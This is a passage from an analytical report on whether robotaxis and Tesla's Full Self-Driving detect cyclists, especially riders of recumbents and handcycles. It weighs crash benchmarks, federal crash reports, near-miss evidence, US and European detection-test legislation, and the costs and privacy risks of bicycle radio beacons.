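Much of the difference between the two studies comes from their estimates for human drivers. The IIHS rate implies that humans would have had about 2.5 cyclist crashes over those 50 million miles, while Waymo's benchmark implies about 12. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 of that gap. Most of the rest probably comes from location. In the IIHS study, 32 percent of Waymo's miles were in San Francisco, compared with only 12 percent of the human miles. The human miles also came from whole urban areas, including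 suburbs where there may be few cyclists.

Waymo's method is better suited to cyclists in this respect, because a car that drives mostly in the centre of San Francisco encounters more of them. Against Waymo's benchmark, the same three crashes would be about 75 percent fewer than expected. But the fact that two reasonable benchmarks differ so much suggests that the interval of 74 to 94 percent is too narrow, since it accounts for chance in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the benchmark.

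### Criticisms of the comparison

Many critics consider the average human driver too low a standard. Streetsblog USA calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still unacceptable, and Teoh and colleagues note that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on current traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a stricter comparison, an insurance study in which its cars had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than recent human-driven models, though that result isn't specific to cyclists.

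*L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports experts' view that current data reflect limited operating conditions. In the IIHS study, 48 percent of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo says its weighting by location accounts for many such differences, but the weighting can't adjust for time of day. Waymo's cities also get little snow, so a low crash rate in Phoenix is weak evidence of how the cars would perform on an icy street in Minneapolis.

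Robotaxis also carry no driver and often no passengers, so they have fewer people inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 percent of driverless crashes in the federal data involved an empty car. Differences in occupancy accounted for about 42 percent of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that caused injury. This is a good reason to be careful with Waymo's overall injury figure, but occupancy matters much less in crashes with cyclists, since the person hurt is usually on the bicycle.

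Another objection is that a low crash rate doesn't make a city safer if robotaxis add traffic. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco didn't fall between 2023 and 2025. It calls the increase from 2,896 to 2,907 a 2.6 percent rise, but the increase is only 0.4 percent. Waymo's cars drive a small share of the city's miles, so these totals are a poor test of the cars' safety.

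Anthony Perez, a policy manager at Waymo, told Streetsblog NYC that the company wants to get people out of their own cars. Based on Waymo's figures, total cyclist injuries would fall as long as no more than about seven Waymo miles replaced each mile of human driving (65 ÷ 9). But a robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey replaces no driving, so it adds some risk. Streetsblog NYC says Waymo provided no proof that its passengers are giving up their own cars.

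For cyclists, the most relevant criticism is probably that the crash counts leave out some of the harm. Streetsblog USA notes that the IIHS study doesn't cover the danger from robotaxis parked in bike lanes. Waymo's own comparison includes a crash only if something touched the Waymo car, so it leaves out a cyclist who swerves around a robotaxi in a bike lane and is hit by another car. Waymo uses this rule because police data also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. That makes the comparison fair, but this kind of harm is missing from both sets of data.

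### What a federal crash report records

One evening in July 2026, a Waymo car in Miami Beach was driving slowly north and giving way to a pedestrian. A human-driven car pulled out from the opposite kerb, and the Waymo stopped. The other car then began a U-turn and hit a cyclist riding south. The impact threw the bicycle into the front of the stationary Waymo, and the cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, reproduces this account from Waymo's report to NHTSA.

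In the federal data, this is a Waymo crash with a cyclist and a serious injury. But according to the report, the Waymo had already stopped when another driver hit the rider, so there is no sign that a perception error by the Waymo caused the crash. (It isn't one of the nine crashes in Waymo's comparison, which ended in June and didn't include Miami.)

The report also omits the details that would matter most for judging perception. It refers to a "cyclist" and a "bicycle" without specifying the type of bicycle, and it doesn't include whether the software had detected the cyclist, at what distance, or what class it gave her. The coded fields that Jang and the IIHS team used include injuries, airbags, lighting, speed and the movement of the vehicles before the crash, but none identifies a recumbent or records a missed detection.

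A company could include such details in the written narrative, but some narratives omit even simpler facts. Jang found that at least 18 of 241 narratives about injury crashes omitted the injury, and at least 20 of 112 about crashes with airbag deployments omitted the airbag. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the narratives had redactions, and some companies had redacted theirs completely. The absence of any mention of late detection in a narrative is therefore little evidence that the car detected the cyclist in time.

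The companies' choice of words can also affect how readers assign responsibility. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other party. When Jang had a language model read the companies' narratives, it identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven.

Understanding AI used crash reports to review 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 involving a driverless Waymo in which someone was injured or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction. The narratives in the reports would have to be badly wrong to change the finding that other vehicles hit the Waymo in most of these crashes. They are much less useful for judging whether a car braked half a second late for a cyclist.

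Cyclist crashes may not follow the overall pattern. Across all companies, including cars with a human supervisor, Teoh and colleagues found five cyclist crashes that might have merited a police report. They judged that the automated car was, or may have been, the main contributor in three of the five, compared with 23 of 159 for all crashes. This is a very small sample, and the "main contributor" label doesn't distinguish late detection from other mistakes, such as stopping in the wrong place.

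### The San Francisco collision of February 2024

It can be hard to tell whether a crash was a perception failure, as a collision in San Francisco on 6 February 2024 shows. According to Waymo, its driverless car had stopped at a four-way junction while a large truck crossed from the opposite direction. The car set off when its turn came. A cyclist who had been riding behind the truck, hidden from the car's sensors, then turned left across the car's path. The car braked hard once the cyclist was fully in view but couldn't avoid the collision. The cyclist had minor injuries.

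In one sense this was a perception failure, because the car moved off without detecting someone it was about to hit. But the detector had little or no view of the cyclist, so a radio signal from the bicycle might have prevented the crash. A car programmed to drive more cautiously might also have predicted that someone could be following the truck and waited for a clear view.

In its account, Waymo doesn't say how much of the cyclist was visible before the car braked, or for how long. Without sensor recordings, outsiders can't tell whether a better detector would have found the rider sooner, or what the cars detected before the 2025 door crash that injured Jenifer Hanki. Investigators had such data after the Tempe crash, so they could trace the software's errors moment by moment.

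### Near misses

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so they should reveal more. But crash data omit them, even when a car passes within half a metre of a handcyclist it hasn't detected.

CNN tried to collect such events in an investigation published around the start of June. According to SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026), CNN reviewed government records, police reports, lawsuits, city complaints and social media videos, and documented hundreds of incidents with Waymo's cars. Most weren't about cyclists. They included cars that entered construction zones, drove into floods or got in the way of emergency crews. But San Francisco residents had also reported close calls with cyclists, wheelchair users and schoolchildren.

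Waymo told CNN that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is a reasonable point, but complaints can't establish how often things go wrong, because most people never report a close call, and people may be more likely to report a robotaxi than a human driver. Complaints also rarely show the cause. A car that passes too close may have missed the cyclist, misjudged her path, or detected her correctly but left too little room.

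CNN also reviewed about 1,200 crashes that Waymo reported between January 2025 and April 2026. HeadTopics' *Waymo*, a Spanish-language summary of the investigation, says that Waymo's cars appeared not to be at fault in most of them. None of the crashes in which the cars appeared to be at fault caused an injury classed as serious. CNN's evidence documents many mistakes but is compatible with Waymo's low injury rate.

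Companies could report near misses from their own recordings, which would give a more complete count than complaints do. SFist reports that Arizona lawmakers proposed requiring this, but the bill failed to advance. The count could still be incomplete, because software that never detected a cyclist might not register that the car had nearly hit her.

### A Belgian test of Tesla's system

Observers in the car can record mistakes that don't lead to a crash. Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, recorded such mistakes by Tesla's Full Self-Driving. The Straits Times' *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026) reports that the group drove about 400 kilometres over three days in July. The routes included 30 km/h zones, residential zones and cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers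 to overtake cyclists.

Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) reports that the car exceeded the limit on 55 percent of the stretches tested in Brussels's 30 km/h zones, averaging 44 km/h when it did. The car also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists in cycle streets. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, it tried to pass the same cyclist four times on one drive, and the supervising driver stopped it each time.

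Most of this evidence is about whether the car obeys rules, not whether it detects cyclists. A car that repeatedly prepares to overtake a cyclist has almost certainly detected her but doesn't apply the rule that it must stay behind. Much of the speeding wasn't a detection failure either, because the car often read the 30 km/h sign correctly and then showed a limit of 50 a few seconds later. Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* reports that a Citroën C3 on the same routes read every sign correctly and kept showing the right limit, so unclear signs weren't the cause.

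Landymore (2026) reports in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* that the system didn't show the correct speed limit in any of the six cycle streets the group tested. This failure is harder to interpret because the system may have failed to recognize the cycle-street signs, which would be a perception error, or it may have recognized them but had no rule for what they mean.

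In the three-day test, Johanna.be found that the Tesla was generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them. The group has no obvious reason to flatter Tesla, so this is reasonable evidence that the car detected the ordinary cyclists it met. But three days is far too short to measure rare failures to detect cyclists, and the published findings don't include detection rates or mention unusual bicycles.

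Speeding still makes perception errors more dangerous. With a half-second response and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 30 km/h and almost 19 metres from 44 km/h. A car that first detects a low recumbent bicycle 15 metres away could therefore stop in time at the 30 km/h limit, but not at the 44 km/h the Tesla was driving.

Tesla didn't respond to Reuters, according to the agency's report in The Straits Times. A spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry, which had approved the system, said that the system keeps learning and that the driver remains fully responsible. The results apply to a camera-based system with a human supervisor, so they aren't evidence about how Waymo's cars detect cyclists.

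### How many unusual bicycles the record could contain

By the 3/n rule, ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure. Suppose one cyclist in 500 rides an unusual bicycle. A fleet would need 15 million encounters with cyclists (30,000 × 500) to meet 30,000 riders of unusual bicycles. If one unusual bicycle in 20 is a handcycle, the fleet would need 300 million encounters with cyclists to rule out the same failure rate for handcycles.

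Waymo has probably passed the first of these totals, 15 million encounters with cyclists. At the earlier rough rate of ten cyclists an hour, or one every two miles, that many encounters would take 30 million miles. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would include about 136 million encounters, about 270,000 of them with unusual bicycles. The real numbers of encounters could be several times higher or lower.

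The public can learn very little about riders of unusual bicycles from the crash totals. If these riders also account for one in 500 of the cyclist injury crashes expected of human drivers, Waymo's benchmark for them is 65 ÷ 500, or 0.13 crashes. Even if Waymo's cars were ten times as likely as human drivers to be in such a crash, the expected number would be only 1.3, and there would be a 27 percent chance of none. The fleet would have to drive about 6.3 billion miles without such a crash, or 23 times as far as it has driven so far, to show that its cars were safer than human drivers for these riders.

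Waymo could answer the question much sooner from detection records, because every encounter provides a result, not just the very few that end in a crash. Once a rider is close and clearly in view, software can trace her back through the earlier frames and find how far away she was when the detector first reported her. Waymo could then compare that distance for handcycles and upright bicycles, though the comparison would leave out any riders the detector never reported.

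## Required detection tests and bicycles that broadcast their position

A required detection test would apply to the companies that make self-driving cars, and would help every cyclist within range of a car's sensors. A beacon, a small radio transmitter on the bicycle, could also reveal a rider hidden behind a building, but only if she carries one and the car has a receiver. US law requires neither detection tests nor beacons. The federal bills that come closest to requiring a test refer to "bicyclists" without listing types of bicycle, so a company might comply without testing a recumbent or a handcycle.

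### The vision test in Congress, 2017 to 2026

The League of American Bicyclists compares its "vision test" to the one people take for a driving licence, according to Sierra Club's *Self-Driving Cars Don't See Cyclists Either*. In *Why the League is Opposed to the AV START Act*, the League asks that manufacturers prove their cars can detect, recognize and anticipate all road users, and respond to their movements.

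The AV START Act, which the U.S. Congress (2017) considered but never passed, would have required much less. A manufacturer would have filed a report describing how it was addressing nine subjects, including how its system senses bicyclists, pedestrians and animals in or crossing the car's path. The company would have run its own tests, and the Transportation Secretary could not have blocked sales based on the report.

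Two days after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018, the League urged its members to press senators for vision-test wording, as Bicycle Retailer's *LAB urges changes to Senate bill regulating autonomous vehicles* (2018) reports. The League got "sense of" changed to "detection, classification, and response", according to MassBike's *Federal Advocacy*. This was an improvement because companies would have had to explain how their cars classify cyclists, but they still would not have had to meet a pass mark. LegiScan's *US SB1885* (2017) records that the bill died in the Senate.

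The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, introduced in the House in February, would go further by requiring a manufacturer to have a safety case before selling a car with Level 3, 4 or 5 automation. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. It would have to explain how the car can "detect and respond appropriately to any vulnerable road user likely to be present". The company would choose its own criteria for success and hand over the safety case if the Transportation Secretary asked for it.

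The bill defines vulnerable road users broadly, including bicyclists, wheelchair users and any "rider or occupant" of a vehicle that isn't a motor vehicle. This should cover someone inside a velomobile. It less clearly covers someone on a four-wheeled electric cargo cycle, which a regulator might count as a motor vehicle.

The weak point is the phrase "likely to be present", because a company could argue that velomobiles are too rare to be likely on any particular street. But even if only one cyclist in 10,000 rides one, Waymo's cars have probably encountered thousands of them.

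A House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, one of the bill's two sponsors, withdrew her support and voted no. In June, Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the same committee's main car-safety bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, had no major provisions on automated vehicles.

A substitute text of that bill (*Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389*, 2026) would, however, require automatic emergency braking (AEB) in new passenger cars to detect and respond to bicyclists in daylight and darkness, with both "high and low-reflectance" targets. The reflectance requirement is useful because many cars failed to brake for dummies in reflective clothing in the German and American track tests.

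The substitute is weaker than the bill it draws on, the *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026*, which named any "bicyclist, motorcyclist, other cyclist, or other vulnerable road user". The words "other cyclist" could have given regulators a reason to test tricycles and handcycles, but the substitute omits those words. It also allows up to six years between enactment and compliance, while the original allowed four and a half.

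| Bill | Applies to | What the car or company must do | Who runs the tests | Bicycle types named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV START Act (2017) | Automated cars | Describe how the system senses cyclists | Manufacturer | None |
| SELF DRIVE Act (2026, as introduced) | Levels 3 to 5 | Detect and respond to vulnerable road users likely to be present | Manufacturer | None |
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (May 2026 substitute) | New passenger cars | Brake automatically for cyclists | Manufacturer, to a federal standard | None |

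A separate bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers driverless trucks. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, it would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard. Manufacturers would then certify their own trucks with a safety case, which would have to cover the detection of vulnerable road users.

None of this is law. The House transportation committee passed BUILD America 250 in May, but campaigners want the committee to drop it now that Democrats have won the House (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, has said he won't start from scratch. Consumer Reports wants Congress to pass the car-safety provisions, including the one on cyclists, separately if funding disputes delay the bill.

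### Would companies train for the test?

The industry's trade association supports federal tests of "behavioral competencies", which are things a car must be able to do, such as respond to a vulnerable road user. The League said in a February statement, reproduced in MoBikeFed's *What the future of self-driving car safety regulation looks like* (2026), that these tests "may capture much of what we want". But the statement describes a test of how cars "detect and respond" and omits the older demand that they also *recognize* cyclists, so a car could pass while treating a recumbent bicycle as a generic object.

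Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that a group representing Waymo pushed for the SELF DRIVE Act, which would override some state laws. As introduced, the bill could prevent California from requiring self-driving cars to pass a state bicycle-detection test before they can be sold.

NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, has started work on competency tests without waiting for Congress. Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency, wants the requirements finished before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency plans to ask for public comments first. It is also funding a three-year, $5 million industry consortium to gather data for the first performance standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing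 an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

Marc Scribner of the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues that fixed performance standards suit driverless vehicles poorly. In Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026), he says there is no agreement yet on the right standard or how to test it, and he prefers safety cases. His argument is about trucks but applies to cars too. It is strongest for matters of judgement, such as how long to wait behind a slow cyclist. A standard for detection is easier to define, because a tester can measure the distance at which the software first detects a rider.

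A more serious problem is that companies could train for a fixed test. Morrison wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a car meets the requirements. If the standard specified one upright, one recumbent and one handcycle dummy, a company could buy all three and train its detector on thousands of recordings of them. The detector might then recognize those three dummies perfectly and still miss a real handcycle of a different make.

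Training for a test can benefit recumbent riders, for example if a company adds hundreds of real recumbents to its training data in order to pass. The test should be easier to pass by learning about bicycles in general than by memorizing the dummies.

One way to do that is to publish a long list of cycles and choose from it at random. Suppose the list has 40 cycles and the tester picks ten. A car that can detect only 30 of the 40 would have about a 3.5 percent chance of detecting all ten. The company would still know in advance every cycle its car might face. Testers would also have to repeat the test when the software changes significantly.

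### What the law requires now

In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal standard measures whether a driverless car detects cyclists. In July, NHTSA exempted Zoox's robotaxi from parts of eight standards, which concern equipment such as wipers, mirrors and brakes. The agency can still act after something goes wrong. Waymo recalled thousands of cars this year after some drove through construction zones at speed.

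The requirements for cars with human drivers are little stricter. The AEB standard that NHTSA issued in 2024 covers other vehicles and pedestrians but not cyclists. Bell (2026), in *New Federal Legislation Would Make It Safer to Ride Your Bike*, says the agency left them out because it considered the research immature. The agency had made a similar argument about its safety ratings in 2022, calling cyclists "technically more challenging" to detect. Streetsblog USA's *Feds Must Make New Cars Safer for Bikers, Too* replied that Europe, Japan and Australia were already testing cars with cyclists or had committed to doing so. In 2025 the League's Ken McLeod wrote in CleanTechnica that, unless Congress acted, NHTSA would not publicly test AEB with cyclists until the end of 2027.

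European rules are stricter, and an authority must approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. The EU's General Safety Regulation requires AEB that responds to cyclists, and this has applied to all new cars since July 2026. UN Regulation 152 sets the technical requirements, and its tests use a standard cyclist target. EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires fully automated vehicles to detect and respond to other road users, including cyclists.

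UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. Drivers may use these systems only on roads where cyclists are banned, so the regulation does not address cyclist detection. UN negotiators have drafted a broader regulation for automated driving that relies heavily on safety cases and audits.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tells ministers to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Such a driver would notice a handcycle, so a car that regularly missed handcycles would arguably fall short. But somebody would have to test for this, and the Act itself doesn't list the objects a car must detect or specify a detection test. The government planned to bring the full system into force in late 2027.

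| Rule | Applies to | Must the car detect cyclists? | Unusual bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 lane keeping | Used only where cyclists are banned | Not named |
| EU General Safety Regulation, UN Regulation 152 | AEB in new cars | Yes | Not named |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | Yes | Not named |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Self-driving vehicles in Britain | Implied by the general standard | Implied at most |
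| US AEB standard (2024) | New cars | No | No |
| US government safety ratings | New cars | No | No |

### How a bicycle beacon works

A beacon calculates its position from satellite signals and broadcasts it to nearby receivers. In the American SAE J2735 standard, the message format for people outside cars includes the time, a temporary identity number, position and its estimated accuracy, speed and heading. It also gives the type of user, with "pedalcyclist" as one option. An optional field can record a bicycle trailer, but the format has no value for a recumbent, tandem or velomobile.

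The beacon can send up to ten messages a second. Its range is typically a few hundred metres with a clear path, but buildings can reduce it sharply. The delay is usually a tenth of a second or less, in which a cyclist at 5 metres per second moves no more than half a metre. The receiver can correct for most of this movement because each message includes the time.

Position error is a bigger problem. An ordinary satellite receiver can be wrong by several metres, and tall buildings make it worse by blocking and reflecting the signals. Suppose a cyclist rides down the middle of a lane and the sideways errors follow a normal distribution:

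| Standard deviation of the error | Chance of placing her in the right traffic lane (3.3 m wide) | Chance of placing her in the right bike lane (1.5 m wide) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 49% | 24% |
| 0.5 m | 99.9% | 87% |

With the larger error, a car couldn't tell whether the cyclist was in the bike lane or directly in front of the car. Achieving the smaller error generally requires a better receiver and correction data, which add to the cost.

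Even a rough position can help when a building hides the rider. Suppose a cyclist rides out of a side street at 5 metres per second, and a wall hides her until she is 5 metres from the car's path. When she comes into view, the car, travelling at 10 metres per second, is 10 metres from the crossing point but needs about 13 metres to stop. If a radio message gives her position two seconds earlier, the car is still 30 metres away and has plenty of room to stop. An error of 2.5 metres along her route changes her estimated arrival by only half a second.

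But the car can't tell from the message alone whether she will stop at the junction or is on a path behind the wall. If it braked hard for every such message, it would constantly brake unnecessarily. It is more sensible to slow down until the sensors have a clear view.

Trials have shown that the radio link works but provide much weaker evidence about safety. Most trials with bicycles have been small demonstrations with equipped vehicles, which can't show whether beacons reduce collisions in ordinary traffic. New York City ran a larger trial with radios in about 3,000 vehicles and had to add other positioning methods because Manhattan's buildings made satellite positioning less accurate. A cheap receiver on a bicycle would probably be at least as inaccurate there. Bell mentions the Coalition for Cyclist Safety's work on beacons but gives no figures for collisions avoided.

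### How many encounters beacons would cover

A beacon helps only if the bicycle transmits and the car listens. If 30 percent of bicycles transmit, 50 percent of cars listen, and the two are unrelated, then

coverage = 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15

so 15 percent of encounters are covered. If a fifth of collisions involve a hidden rider, and beacons prevent half of those they cover, they would prevent 1.5 percent of all collisions. Covering 90 percent of encounters would take about 95 percent of both bicycles and cars.

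Coverage improves if equipped bicycles and cars are concentrated in the same places. Suppose half of all encounters happen in a city where 50 percent of bicycles transmit and 80 percent of cars can receive the signal, and the other half in a city where the figures are 10 and 20 percent. The averages are still 30 and 50 percent, but coverage is (40 + 2) ÷ 2, or 21 percent.

Beacons could cover a larger share of encounters with robotaxis, because one company controls the whole fleet and could put a receiver in every car. In the first example, that would cover 30 percent of encounters. A required detection test would apply to every encounter those cars have, including those with riders who don't carry a beacon.

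### What riders gain and what they risk

For someone on an unusual bicycle, the most useful part of the message may be the class "pedalcyclist". A lidar might measure the exact position of a handcycle that the detector can't classify, while the beacon gives a rough position and the correct class. If only one object nearby fits the message, the software can combine the lidar position with the beacon's class, predict that the rider will move like a cyclist, and leave enough room when passing. The car shouldn't rely on the message alone, because a transmitter can be faulty or somebody could send a false position.

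Riders would bear most of the cost of beacons unless carmakers or governments paid for them. An electric bicycle already has a battery that can power a beacon, but a handcycle or recumbent without a motor would need a separate battery that its owner has to keep charged.

Beacons also broadcast people's movements. Changing the identity number every few minutes makes a rider harder to follow. Adding bicycle types to the message format would help cars predict how a rider might move, but could make people on rare bicycles easier to track. If the message specified "handcycle" and only one person in the neighbourhood rode one, anyone with a receiver could recognize her even after her number changed.

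Riders without beacons could be blamed after a crash, and they could also face more danger if cars treat the lack of a signal as evidence that no cyclist is there. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a cyclist is behind a parked van. If 30 percent of cyclists transmit, receiving no signal lowers that chance only to about 3.6 percent. If 95 percent transmit, it falls to about 0.3 percent. Software that weighs risks this way might then pass the van faster, putting the few riders without beacons in more danger than before. Regulators could prevent this by barring cars from driving less cautiously because they receive no signal, and lawmakers could specify that a missing beacon is not evidence that the rider was at fault.
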